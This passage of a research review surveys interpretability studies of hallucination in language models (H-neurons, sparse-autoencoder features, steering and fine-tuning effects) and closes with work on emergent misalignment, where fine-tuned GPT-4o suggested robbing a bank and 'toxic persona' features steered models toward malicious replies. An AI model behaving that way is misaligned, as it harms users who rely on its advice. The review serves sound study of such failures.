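The trigger for refusal may also differ between models. All 147 of Qwen's refusals came on questions about events after its training data ends, and nearly all of those questions name a year. Qwen never refused questions about older, obscure facts, though it got about two thirds of them wrong. Its refusals therefore seem to depend at least partly on the date in the question, and an unfamiliar fact is not enough to trigger one.

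## Hallucination-linked neurons traced back to the base model

Ferrando and colleagues' known-entity features were already present in the base model, so at least one signal related to hallucination forms during pretraining. Knowing when models begin to make confident errors helps determine when that signal forms.

### When confident errors begin

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied this question by training small transformers on biographies they generated for fictional people. Each biography gives a birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and home city. None of these facts follows from the others, so a model can reliably predict someone's birthplace only if it has learned it.

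Learning went through three phases. The model first learned how common each answer was overall. Its loss then plateaued at the level achievable using these frequencies alone. Finally, it began to link people to their own attributes. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

In the third phase, as soon as the model learned facts about individuals, it also began making overconfident predictions about people it had never seen. Suppose there are 200 equally common birthplaces. During the plateau, the model gives each one a probability of 1/200, so its loss is ln 200, or 5.3 nats, for everyone. Later, when predicting a stranger's birthplace, it gives one city a probability of 90% and spreads the other 10% evenly over the rest. If that city is right for only one stranger in 200, the average loss on strangers rises to about 7.6 nats.

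Zucchet and colleagues also trained a new model from scratch, forcing it to use the attention patterns of a reference model. When those patterns came from after the reference model's plateau, the new model had no plateau. This suggests that the model must learn to attend to the right name before it can learn facts, and probably before it can make confident errors about unfamiliar people.

A real model is unlikely to have such a clear starting point, because its training data repeats some facts thousands of times and includes others only once. The biographies also contain no examples of someone saying they don't know, so these models had no chance to learn to decline to answer.

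### New sources of error after pretraining

Zucchet and colleagues found that fine-tuning on new individuals quickly corrupted the facts a model had already stored. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues found a similar effect with real facts in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 questions it could already answer and 8,000 it could not, then tested it on other questions it had been able to answer. Accuracy on these peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the new facts. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

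They then varied the names in the new facts. Invented names that resemble real ones, such as "Bergadena" for a city, caused more forgetting as their number grew. Random codes such as "Loc_fcfb42" caused almost none, even with a million new facts. The forgetting therefore seems more likely to come from overlap between similar names than from a lack of storage space.

Reinforcement learning can add errors too. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, trained six open models with rewards that depended only on the final answer. If a model writes in its reasoning that Mount Everest is in Arizona but still answers the question correctly, the reward can reinforce the false statement. Atmakuru and Goyal turned such statements into multiple-choice questions and tested the models at eight checkpoints. After a model had produced a false statement in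 training, its rate of choosing that statement rose by 4.83 points on average, compared with 0.17 points for false statements about questions outside the training set. The increase was about the same for statements the model had retracted in its reasoning as for those it had not.

The control rules out a general change in how the models answer multiple-choice questions. But the models never trained on the control questions, so this comparison can't separate the effect of rewarding a false statement from the effect of training on the question. Atmakuru and Goyal also note that a model which picks a false statement from a list may not produce it unprompted.

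### Selecting the neurons

*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looked for individual MLP neurons that signal hallucination in six instruction-tuned models. They sampled ten answers to each of many questions from the TriviaQA dataset. They kept 1,000 questions that the model got right all ten times and 1,000 that it got wrong all ten times without refusing, which removed questions where the outcome depended on chance.

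GPT-4o then marked the words in each response that contained the actual answer. For every neuron j and token, they measured the neuron's contribution to the output of its layer's MLP:

cⱼ = ‖aⱼwⱼ‖ / ‖h‖

Here aⱼ is the neuron's activation, wⱼ is the vector of its output weights, and h is the whole output of the MLP. If a neuron adds a vector of length 0.2 to an output of length 10, its contribution is 0.02. The measure ignores the sign of the activation.

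They averaged the contributions over the answer tokens and, separately, over the remaining tokens. They then trained a logistic regression to distinguish the answer tokens of wrong responses from everything else. (The paper's formula labels the right answers instead, which seems to be a mistake, since it contradicts the text.) An L1 penalty set most of the weights to zero, and the neurons with positive weights are the H-neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, these are about 35 of 348,160 neurons, or 0.01%.

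To test the detector, Gao and colleagues used equal numbers of faithful and hallucinated responses, so guessing would score 50%. These are some of the accuracies, with those for equally many random neurons in brackets:

| Model | Share of neurons | TriviaQA | Biomedical questions | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.035% | 78% (62%) | 76% (59%) | 91% (81%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.010% | 77% (62%) | 71% (56%) | 72% (57%) |
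| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.002% | 70% (56%) | 66% (53%) | 43% (51%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001% | 83% (68%) | 74% (67%) | 97% (70%) |

The detector carries over from trivia to biomedical questions, so it does more than recognise topics from its training set. It could still be responding to how obscure a question is, because the right and wrong responses come from different questions. Its high scores on invented entities may come from distinguishing answers from refusals, since the only faithful response to a question about something that doesn't exist is to decline or object. In Llama 3.1 8B, the detector did worse than guessing.

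### Scaling the neurons up and down

To test whether the neurons affect behaviour, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by a factor between 0 and 3. They suspected that hallucination is one form of over-compliance, a tendency to give users what they seem to want at the expense of truth or safety. They therefore measured four behaviours: accepting a false premise, following misleading context, giving up a correct answer when the user doubts it, and obeying harmful instructions.

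All four generally increased with the scaling factor, though not always steadily. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, giving up correct answers became more common at first and then less common. The average slope was about 3.0 in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. If these slopes are in percentage points per unit of scaling, raising the factor from 0 to 3 increased compliance by about 9 points in the smaller models and 7 in the larger ones.

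These experiments leave the link to hallucination itself mostly untested. The reported results don't include how scaling changes the rate of wrong answers to ordinary factual questions, which is the behaviour used to select the neurons. In the test with misleading context, the model has to answer from a text containing invented facts. A model that follows the text is being faithful to its source, which is the opposite of hallucinating under a common definition.

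Gao and colleagues also don't describe scaling random neurons as a control, although they used random neurons to evaluate the detector. Tripling the activity of any influential neurons might make a model more likely to abandon a correct answer. The team acknowledges that simple scaling isn't enough to reduce hallucinations while keeping a model useful.

### An independent test

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. Detection worked again, with AUROCs for Gemma of 0.81 on TriviaQA, 0.97 on biomedical questions and 0.63 on a set of web search questions. They then scaled the neurons and measured the share of correct answers, this time with a control:

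| Model and questions | Unchanged | H-neurons set to zero | H-neurons doubled | Random neurons from the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, biomedical | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

The table gives little support for Cavus and colleagues' conclusion that the H-neurons have a causal effect beyond that of random ones. In Gemma, random neurons account for 1.4 of the 2.4 points, and in MedGemma they changed accuracy twice as much as the H-neurons did, in the opposite direction. The reported significance tests compare the H-neurons only with the unchanged model.

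Setting the H-neurons to zero also made the models slightly less accurate. That is surprising if these neurons cause false answers, but the scoring counted refusals as wrong. The models may have refused more often, as the over-compliance account predicts, or they may have lost some knowledge. As in Vicentino's experiment, separate counts of wrong answers and refusals would help distinguish these explanations.

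The choice of neurons was also partly arbitrary. Of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma across the three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron the method had left out. When several neurons carry nearly the same signal, the L1 penalty tends to keep one and drop the rest, and small changes in the data can alter which one it keeps. Cavus and colleagues reran the selection on resampled data and measured how much the resulting sets overlapped. They divided the number of neurons two sets shared by the number of distinct neurons in the two combined, so two sets of nine that share six have an overlap of 0.5. The average overlap was between 0.45 and 0.69, depending on the dataset. No neuron was selected for all three datasets.

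The signal may also be limited to factual recall. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained detectors in six domains for each of five models. The detectors' average AUROC was 0.783 in the domain they were trained on but only 0.563 in other domains. However, the domains included financial sentiment, moral judgement and finding vulnerable code, and misjudging a sentence's sentiment is hardly a hallucination. Cavus and colleagues found better transfer between question-answering datasets, with AUROCs from 0.63 to 0.87.

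### From the instruction-tuned model to the base model

A neuron keeps its place in the network throughout training, so neuron 4,146 in layer 16 of the base model is the same unit after instruction tuning. Researchers therefore don't have to match neurons across training stages the way they match SAE features, although a neuron's function can still change.

Gao and colleagues used two tests to check whether the H-neurons predate instruction tuning. They first applied each detector, without retraining, to the corresponding base model, with a prompt that made it give short answers. They measured AUROC because instruction tuning can shift all activations up or down, which would make the old threshold useless. The detectors beat chance in all six models on all three question sets, with AUROC above 0.86 for the Mistral models on TriviaQA.

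Beating chance is weak evidence here, since random neurons reached 56% to 68% accuracy on TriviaQA in the instruction-tuned models. Transferring the random-neuron detectors to the base model as well would show how much of the result is specific to the H-neurons. The signal is probably real in the Mistral models, where the scores are high.

The second test measured how far instruction tuning had moved each neuron's weights. For its input weights and its output weights, they computed

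Δⱼ = 1 − cos(wⱼ before tuning, wⱼ after tuning)

They put the two distances on a common scale, averaged them, and ranked all neurons from the most changed (0) to the least changed (1). A typical neuron has a rank of 0.5. The H-neurons averaged about 0.97 in Mistral Small, so instruction tuning changed them less than almost all other neurons. In the Gemma and Llama models, the averages were above 0.58. Where an average is close to 0.58, the H-neurons changed only a little less than a typical neuron, even if the difference is statistically significant.

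The H-neurons may rotate less partly because their weights are larger, since the contribution measure favours neurons with large output weights. The same change rotates a longer vector less. If training adds a perpendicular vector of length 0.1 to a weight vector of length 1, Δ is about 0.005, but if the original vector has length 2, Δ is only 0.0012. Comparing the H-neurons with neurons whose weights are of similar size would settle this. The test also leaves out the gate weights, a second set of input weights that helps determine when a neuron fires in these models.

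Gao and colleagues conclude that the H-neurons emerge during pretraining. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that the signal exists by the end of pretraining, and it could have formed at any point before then. They also didn't scale the neurons in the base models, so it is unknown whether the neurons affect behaviour there.

Testing a detector at each public checkpoint of a model such as Pythia or OLMo could narrow down when the signal appears. Zucchet and colleagues' results suggest that it would appear around the time a model starts to learn individual facts. Each checkpoint would need its own labels, because an earlier checkpoint may not be able to answer a question that the final model answers correctly.

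### Following sparse features through fine-tuning

In *MoRFI*, Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026) followed hallucination-linked SAE features across fine-tuning checkpoints and steered them. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on short factual questions. For each model, they made seven training sets of equal size, with between 0% and 100% of the facts unknown to the model. They trained on each set for six different durations, from fewer than 10 epochs to 50, which gave 42 checkpoints per model. Most of these checkpoints are the ends of separate runs, so they aren't successive states of a single model. No comparable study of pretraining checkpoints seems to exist yet.

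The models were not trained to decline to answer, so Dimakopoulos and colleagues count every wrong answer as a hallucination. Hallucinations increased with the share of unknown facts, and this increase was larger with longer training.

They read all the checkpoints of a model with one public SAE for its middle layer. This keeps the feature numbers comparable, but the SAE can't show any new direction that fine-tuning created. The selection then works as follows:

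1. Draw a random sample of the test questions, with repeats allowed, and average each feature's activation over the questions and training lengths. This leaves seven values per feature, one for each share of unknown facts.
2. Keep the feature if two statistical tests both find a steady rise or fall. A single pair of neighbouring values in the wrong order is acceptable.
3. Rank the remaining features by their total change and keep the top 1,000 in each direction.
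4. Repeat this with 1,000 random samples and keep only the features selected every time.

This left between 160 and 713 candidates in each direction. The repeated sampling shows that a trend doesn't depend on particular questions, but it can't reveal differences between training runs. If one run happened to raise a feature's activation, the increase would appear in every sample. Repeating the fine-tuning with other random seeds would reveal such differences.

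The candidates then went through a steering test on the checkpoint trained longest on unknown facts alone. Dimakopoulos and colleagues added or subtracted each feature's direction, kept the 40 that raised accuracy most, and tuned the strength for each. These are the best results from a single feature:

| Model | Trained on unknown facts | With steering | Trained on known facts | Share of the gap closed | Feature |
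|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 39% | 21682, subtracted |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.1% | 22.7% | 36.0% | 21% | 5105, added |
| Mistral 7B | 15.7% | 21.9% | 31.9% | 38% | 7859, subtracted |

The gains carried over almost fully to new questions, so they don't come from tuning the steering strengths on one set of questions. They also appeared at the checkpoints with the least training in all but one case, and grew with longer training. Steering at several checkpoints gives better evidence than steering only the final model, because it shows the features can affect the output at several stages of fine-tuning.

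The control is weaker because the candidates shown are the best of several hundred, while the ten control features were chosen only for changing least and could include features that never fire. Dimakopoulos and colleagues found that steering with most of these ten lowered accuracy. A fairer control would put several hundred features without a trend through the same search and compare the best of them with the best candidates.

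For the leading features, 72% to 87% of the answers that steering corrected were to questions that the model trained on known facts also got right. They take this as a sign that fine-tuning had blocked access to stored facts without erasing them.

Another explanation is that steering makes the model name countries more often. Llama's feature 20649 fires on locations. Of the answers corrected by steering it, 56% were about the country where something was created and were also answered correctly by the model trained on known facts. Questions about where something was created make up only about 9% of the training data. They have few likely answers, so a push towards common countries could fix many of them without restoring any particular memory. Counting how often the steered model wrongly names the same countries would test this.

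The direction of steering is also hard to explain. All three features in the table became less active as the share of unknown facts rose. If that decline caused the errors, adding the features back should help, as it did in Gemma. But in Llama and Mistral, the best results came from subtracting them, which pushes the model further in the direction fine-tuning had already moved it. Even where steering reversed the change, the best steering strengths went far beyond the activations of the model trained on known facts. Dimakopoulos and colleagues suggest that later layers can tolerate a range of such disturbances, and they don't claim to have found the mechanism of forgetting.

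## Screening error-linked features in multiple-choice questions

Dimakopoulos and colleagues' best features raised accuracy by a few points, but it was unclear whether they recovered stored facts or pushed the model towards likely answers. Multiple-choice questions make such problems easier to study because each answer is a letter, and the model's preference between two letters can be measured as a single number. Researchers can also change the layout or reorder the options without changing the question, which exposes features that respond to format. The studies below used only finished models, so they help researchers choose and test candidate features but don't show when those features formed during training.

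### Ranking features by what they write

*HalluSAE* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) ranks features by what they add to the output, whereas most of the selection methods so far rank them by when they fire. The study used Gemma 2 9B and public SAEs with 131,072 features at each of the model's 42 layers. GPT-4o, and then a human reviewer, marked a response as a hallucination if it conflicted with the reference answer.

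Chen and colleagues first narrowed down the layers. At each layer, they averaged the SAE activations over all factual responses and measured each response's squared distance from that average. Hallucinated and factual responses were about equally far from it up to layer 22. The difference between their distances then grew from 5,862 at layer 23 to 121,245 at layer 35, and the researchers kept these 13 layers. They call the change a phase transition, but squared distances also grow when all activations get larger, as they tend to in later layers. Activations 4.5 times as large would produce the same increase. Still, the detector built on these layers performed best, with an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.81 for the first 13 layers, 0.83 for 13 random ones and 0.88 for the last 13. Using all 42 layers, with about four times as many features, gave 0.91.

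They then ranked the features by direct logit attribution. A logit is a token's score before the model converts scores to probabilities. It is the dot product of the last residual stream vector with u, the token's row of the unembedding matrix (ignoring normalisation). A feature with activation zᵢ and decoder direction dᵢ therefore has a direct effect on the gap between a wrong and a right answer of

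Cᵢ = zᵢ · dᵢᵀ(u_wrong − u_right)

If the activation is 8 and the direction's dot product with the difference is 0.25, the feature adds 2 to the wrong answer's lead, which multiplies the odds of the wrong answer over the right one by e², or about 7.4. Chen and colleagues kept the 100 features with the largest average effect and trained a logistic regression on them. It reached an AUROC of 0.93 on new questions from the same dataset, HaluEval, and 0.80 on TriviaQA. A regression on 100 random features from the same layers reached 0.76 on HaluEval and 0.68 on TriviaQA.

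To find features that people could interpret, they searched the top 50 for ones whose strongest activations came only from hallucinations and that fired much more on hallucinated than on factual responses. They present four:

| Layer and feature | Errors in its top examples | Hallucinations in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 27, feature 9659 | Always gives the year 1993 | 10 |
| 28, feature 87984 | Shifts numbers, for example by four years | 10 |
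| 23, feature 71479 | Confuses people in one field, such as Tesla and Edison | 9 |
| 24, feature 35793 | Confuses celebrities, such as Tolkien and Rowling | 10 |

Feature 71479 doesn't meet the criterion because one of its top ten examples was factual. The other three features are unlikely to have met it by chance. Half of the responses were hallucinations, so an unrelated feature's top ten examples would all be hallucinations only about once in 1,024 tries. But the features' labels may be too strong. A feature that only promotes "1993" would look the same as feature 9659 if 1993 was rarely the right answer.

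Chen and colleagues describe these features as driving hallucination, but they didn't ablate or steer any of them. Direct logit attribution can't replace such a test because it leaves out everything that later layers do, and the 18 layers after layer 23 can amplify or cancel what a feature adds. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) found that the two components of DeepMind's Chinchilla model with the largest direct effects on multiple-choice answers had much smaller total effects. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes one reason for such discrepancies. When researchers ablate an attention head, later components often change their output in ways that partly make up for the loss.

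### Editing a feature just before an invented detail

Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, edited individual features, but only in a few examples. They count an answer as a hallucination if it contradicts or goes beyond the source text in the prompt. Their detector, RAGLens, records each feature's highest activation in an answer and ranks features by mutual information, a measure of how well that activation predicts whether the answer is a hallucination. It then combines the top 1,000 features in an additive model, with a separate learned curve for each feature.

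One of the most predictive features in Llama 3.1 8B is 22790, which fires just before unsupported numbers and dates, for example on "of" in "at the age of". Feature 71784 in Llama 2 13B fires on invented opening hours and ratings. Xiong and colleagues set each feature to three values just before the detail and let the model continue:

| Feature | Text so far | Set to −20 | Set to 0 | Set to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
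| 22790 | "age of" | "30" | "25" | "an unspecified age" |
| 22790 | "scheduled to be released in" | "2016" | "the future" | "an unspecified time frame" |
| 71784 | A heading for opening hours | Invented hours | The same invented hours | The hours in the source |
| 71784 | "no information available for the business's hours on" | "Mondays" | "Mondays" | "holidays" |

Raising the feature removed the false detail in all four examples, while setting it to zero left a false detail in three. If the features caused the false details, one would expect the opposite. Xiong and colleagues suggest that feature 22790 activates when the model detects that a detail may lack support. It would then predict hallucinations without causing them.

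A simpler possibility is that the feature's direction promotes words such as "unspecified", which appeared in both of its examples. Direct logit attribution could check this with little computation. The study also has no random control, and four examples are too few to show how often the edits work. Xiong and colleagues note that some features, including 71784 in many cases, fire only once the model is already writing the false detail, which is too late to prevent it. To correct answers, they therefore tell the model which passages look unsupported and ask it to revise them.

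### From 81,304 candidates to 55

Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, screened candidate features much more strictly before testing them. They studied the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B and 4B, with SAEs of two sizes at two layers of each model. Their eight datasets cover common sense, science, medicine, misconceptions and fact-checking. They presented each question in three prompt templates and up to four answer orders, and the models answered with either a letter alone or a letter with an explanation. This produced about 1.47 million prompts.

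An error here is simply a wrong letter. To measure how close the model is to the right one, Nourbakhsh and colleagues define a margin

m = g(right letter) − g(strongest wrong letter)

where g(A) = ln(e^logit₁ + e^logit₂ + …) pools the logits of all tokens that spell the letter A, such as versions with and without a leading space. The odds of the right letter against its strongest rival are eᵐ, so the model answers correctly when m is positive.

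They split the original questions into about 60% for discovery, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. All versions of a question went into the same split, so no feature was tested on a question that helped to select it. They trained classifiers on the discovery questions to predict errors and low margins, and regressions to predict the margin and the model's uncertainty. On the test questions, classifiers applied to the last token of the prompt separated wrong from right answers with an average AUROC of 0.715, compared with 0.569 for those applied to the question.

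The selection then narrowed down the features in these steps:

| Stage | Features left | What a feature needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked | 81,304 | A place among the top 100 in at least one model with predictive value on validation questions |
| Eligible | 2,205 | To pass every filter listed below |
| Shortlisted | 300 | The highest total score |
| Tested | 55 | A large direct effect on the letters |

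A feature ranked r-th in a classifier gets Q/log₂(r + 1) toward its score, where Q measures the classifier's validation performance from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). With a validation AUROC of 0.70, Q is 0.4, so the top feature gets 0.4 and the third gets 0.2. Nourbakhsh and colleagues add up these amounts over datasets, prediction targets and token positions, with penalties for features that depend on format, fire very often or predict worse on validation questions.

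The filters for the second stage were:

- evidence from at least two datasets, which serves a similar purpose to Ferrando and colleagues' requirement that a feature work for every entity type;
- a consistent sign, with at least about 80% of the weighted evidence linking the feature to the same outcome;
- activity on at least 100 prompts in one setting, but on fewer than 95% in every setting;
- low dependence on the answer letter, the prompt template, the order of the options, and the topic or wording.

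For the last filter, they measure how much of a feature's activation each of these four factors explains. To isolate the letter, for example, they compare versions of a question that use the same template but move the right answer from A to C. They convert each measure to a percentile among the features in that setting and take the highest of the four as the feature's artifact risk. A feature fails if its risk is above 0.80.

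The cutoffs are percentiles, so the standard is relative, and many features would pass even if all of them depended heavily on format. When the four measures are unrelated, about 59% of features fail in any one setting (1 − 0.8⁴), even if none has artifacts. Features that pass may still have artifacts. Of the 55 tested features, 26 still carried a tag for a moderately high risk, a recognisable topic or format, or very frequent firing.

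In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested more directly for artifacts. They selected features that fire more on step-by-step reasoning than on other text, then inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature, such as "wait", into ordinary text. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, 45% to 90% of the features responded to the inserted tokens. For the rest, a language model wrote ordinary passages that triggered the feature and paraphrases of reasoning text that no longer did. No feature passed every test. The same insertion test would show whether a few typical words are enough to trigger a hallucination feature.

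In the last step of their selection, Nourbakhsh and colleagues use direct logit attribution, with the answer letters serving as the right and wrong answers. Most tested features push consistently towards the right or the wrong letter, but the selection rules also allow features with large effects in both directions. This step probably misses features that work through later layers, for the same reasons as in *HalluSAE*.

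### Small shifts and few corrections

Nourbakhsh and colleagues edited one feature at a time on the test questions, which the models answered by letter alone. For each feature, they picked up to ten prompts where it fired most strongly in a given setting. They set the feature to zero, set it to its average, or raised it by one, two or four standard deviations, a small version of the steering grids that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen recommend. Each edit covered either the last token or the whole question or set of options. As a control, they made the same edits to random features that were active on the test questions.

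| Position and features | Edits | Average size of margin shift | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question, selected | 21,110 | 0.158 | 16 | 17 |
| Question, random | 15,150 | 0.135 | 1 | 9 |
| Options, selected | 20,170 | 0.216 | 19 | 19 |
| Options, random | 13,395 | 0.159 | 7 | 4 |
| Last token, selected | 2,500 | 0.154 | 2 | 9 |
| Last token, random | 9,950 | 0.237 | 18 | 22 |
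| Last token, *HalluSAE* method | 3,650 | 1.760 | 5 | 9 |

At the question and option positions together, the selected features had somewhat more influence than random ones. They shifted the margin by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.146 for the random features, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.014 to 0.067. They also corrected 0.189% of initially wrong answers, compared with 0.058% for the random features, and the interval for that difference also excludes zero.

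The screening found no features that make the models more accurate. The edits at these positions corrected 35 wrong answers and made 36 correct ones wrong. The average signed shift was close to zero, and a feature that helped in one template or answer order often hurt in another.

The threefold difference in correction rates also depends on counting repeated corrections of the same feature-prompt pair. Each pair went through five edits, and a correction counts once for every edit that produces it. The selected features' 35 corrections come from only 14 pairs, while the random features' eight come from eight. The published rates imply about 3,700 initially wrong pairs for the selected features and 2,800 for the random ones, so the shares corrected at least once are 0.38% and 0.29%. A correction that appears under several edits is arguably more robust, but 14 pairs are too few to support much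 of a conclusion.

The result weakens further in a regression that Nourbakhsh and colleagues ran to adjust for how far each edit moved the feature, how many tokens it covered and how often the feature fires. The difference in margin shift fell from 0.041 to 0.021, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.048. Only the difference at the option positions clearly remained, at 0.049. The adjusted figures are more reliable because the random features were not individually matched to the selected ones on firing frequency or edit size. However, the adjustment omits the decoder norm, which also affects how strongly an edit perturbs the model.

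Corrections were probably rare partly because the models assigned such high probabilities to their wrong answers. Averaged over the datasets, the 1B model answered 56% of questions wrongly, and on 52% of questions it gave the wrong letter a probability of at least 0.70. For the 4B model, the figures were 41% and 39%. A wrong letter at 0.70 leads the right one by at least ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, so a typical shift of 0.187 closes less than a quarter of that gap. A feature could therefore contribute to an error even if changing that feature alone would not correct the answer. Small causal effects would be easier to detect on questions where the two letters are nearly tied.

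### Why the last token behaves differently

At the last token, the random features shifted the margin by 0.237, more than the selected features, which shifted it by 0.154. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, offer evidence that may explain this. They trained linear probes on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-8B to predict which option the model would choose. Right after the last option, the probes could predict the winning option's position in the list, but they could predict its letter only near the end of the prompt.

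They separated position from letter by reassigning the letters while leaving the options in place. Probes at the end of the list still identified the chosen option's position but not its new letter, while probes near the answer identified the letter but not the position. The models therefore seem to choose an option first and look up its letter afterwards.

If Gemma 3 works the same way, many of the features that matter at the last token represent letters. The artifact filter removes features that depend on the letter, so it may have removed the most influential ones at that position. The selected features could then have more effect at the option positions, where the model is still comparing answers. This explanation fits the pattern in the table, but nobody has tested it in Gemma 3.

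The same reasoning helps explain the results for the *HalluSAE* method. Nourbakhsh and colleagues adapted it to their own models and layers and found 711 features with nonzero weight in its classifiers. Of these, 679 (95.5%) failed the artifact filter in every setting where the method had selected them. When each setting was counted separately, the failure rate was 98.9%, far above the 59% expected if the two measures were unrelated. But ranking features by their direct effect on "A" versus "B" will naturally find features for letters. The competing answers in the original study were words and numbers, so this result is stronger evidence about the method in multiple-choice tests than about Chen and colleagues' own features.

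These features shifted the margin by 1.76 on average, over eleven times as much as the selected features did at the same position. They corrected 0.332% of wrong answers, about the same as the random features' 0.347%. The probability of the right letter changed by only about half a percentage point on average. Most of the large shifts must therefore have happened where one letter was already far ahead, so that even a big change in the margin barely affected the probability. Studies that report only the change in logits can easily make such an intervention look more important than it is. The comparison is also uneven because the typical *HalluSAE* feature fired on 58% of prompts, compared with 0.13% for the selected and random features.

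### Better rankings and larger sets

These results come from two small models. On the fact-checking dataset, which has three options, the 1B model got 34% right, about the same as guessing. Some of its errors may reflect missing knowledge, which no internal feature could supply. Results could differ for models that know more, or for free-answer questions, where a model can also decline to answer or invent an answer.

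The selection could also start from a better estimate of each feature's effect. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that data on when features fire generally can't determine what an intervention will do. Two models can behave identically on every observed activation and still respond differently when someone pushes an activation in a new direction. In one example, where Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak", ablating the feature that a statistical method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

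Across four models, gradients correctly predicted whether an ablation would raise or lower the right answer's probability in 91% to 97% of cases where it had any effect, compared with 17% to 35% for linear probes. The probes do worse than chance partly because they read only the last token, so they predict no change for a feature that fires elsewhere, which Guo and colleagues count as a miss. Gradients account for the effects of later layers, which direct logit attribution ignores, so they would be a natural replacement for it in Nourbakhsh and colleagues' last step. Gradients are less reliable for large changes in activation. At five times a feature's highest observed activation, most predictions were off by more than half. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that dropping features with little of the expected effect on the output improved steering more than dropping random ones.

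Editing one feature at a time may be the more serious limit. In *CorrSteer*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025) steered Gemma 2 2B with features chosen because their activity during answer generation correlated with correct answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, steering with one feature raised accuracy from 52.2% to 53.0%, and steering with one feature in each layer raised it to 55.5%.

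Many of the features that *CorrSteer* chose for multiple-choice tests relate to structured output. Accuracy stayed at about 3.7% on SimpleQA, which asks for short factual answers without options, so the gains on MMLU probably come from handling the format better rather than recalling more facts. Nourbakhsh and colleagues' filter would probably reject many such features as artifacts, even though they correct real errors on the test. The decision to keep them depends on whether the researcher wants to raise the score or explain why the model gets facts wrong.

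## Features selected because fine-tuning changed them

The studies in the last section compared right and wrong answers within one finished model. A researcher who has checkpoints from before and after a behaviour appeared can instead rank features by how much their activity changed between the two, then steer with the top ones to see which affect the behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic both did this with large commercial models in 2025.

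### Features that rose in misaligned GPT-4o

Fine-tuning a model on bad answers about one subject can make it misbehave on unrelated ones, an effect known as emergent misalignment. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, for example, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the features responsible for this effect. They generated sets of 6,000 wrong answers in nine areas (insecure code and eight kinds of advice, such as health and law) and fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on each set. They then gave each model 44 unrelated prompts and scored its misalignment as the share of replies that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

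They read all the models with one SAE, which they had trained on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model and which has 2.1 million features. The ranking rule is the rise in average activation:

Δᵢ = (average of zᵢ after fine-tuning) − (average of zᵢ before)

The averages cover every token of the 44 prompts except those in the system message. Wang and colleagues averaged Δ over nine misaligned models and numbered the features by rank, so feature 10 had the tenth-largest rise.

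This rule favours features that are active often. A feature whose average goes from 0.50 to 0.60 ranks above one that goes from 0.001 to 0.02, although the second grew twentyfold.

Wang and colleagues then steered GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features at a fixed strength. For the most promising ones, they tuned the strength so that at most 10% of replies became incoherent, and kept the ten features that produced the most misalignment. Feature 10, which they call the toxic persona, had the strongest effect. It fires on quotes from morally questionable characters and on prompts that ask the model to play a character without limits. Several others respond to sarcasm, including feature 89, which fires on long passages of deliberately bad advice.

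Only four of the ten features were among the 100 that rose most, and the other six ranked between 249th and 573rd. None of the nine features that rose most was among the ten. The size of the rise was therefore useful for narrowing 2.1 million features to 1,000, but it was a poor guide to which of those 1,000 mattered.

Steering toward the features made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from them made the misaligned models behave better. The other 990 candidates partly serve as a control, since they also went through the first round of steering. Choosing the best ten of 1,000 on the same prompts probably exaggerates the effects, but the features also worked across several separately fine-tuned models, which chance on one model can't explain.

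The result in the original GPT-4o, which had never trained on the bad answers, shows that the direction could already produce misaligned replies before the fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn many characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the ones who would give such answers. This is plausible, but as with the known-entity features, steering alone can't show that the fine-tuning worked through these directions.

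### From misalignment to hallucination

The ten features don't all cause the same faults. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while feature 31, for sarcasm and satire, could cause factual errors.

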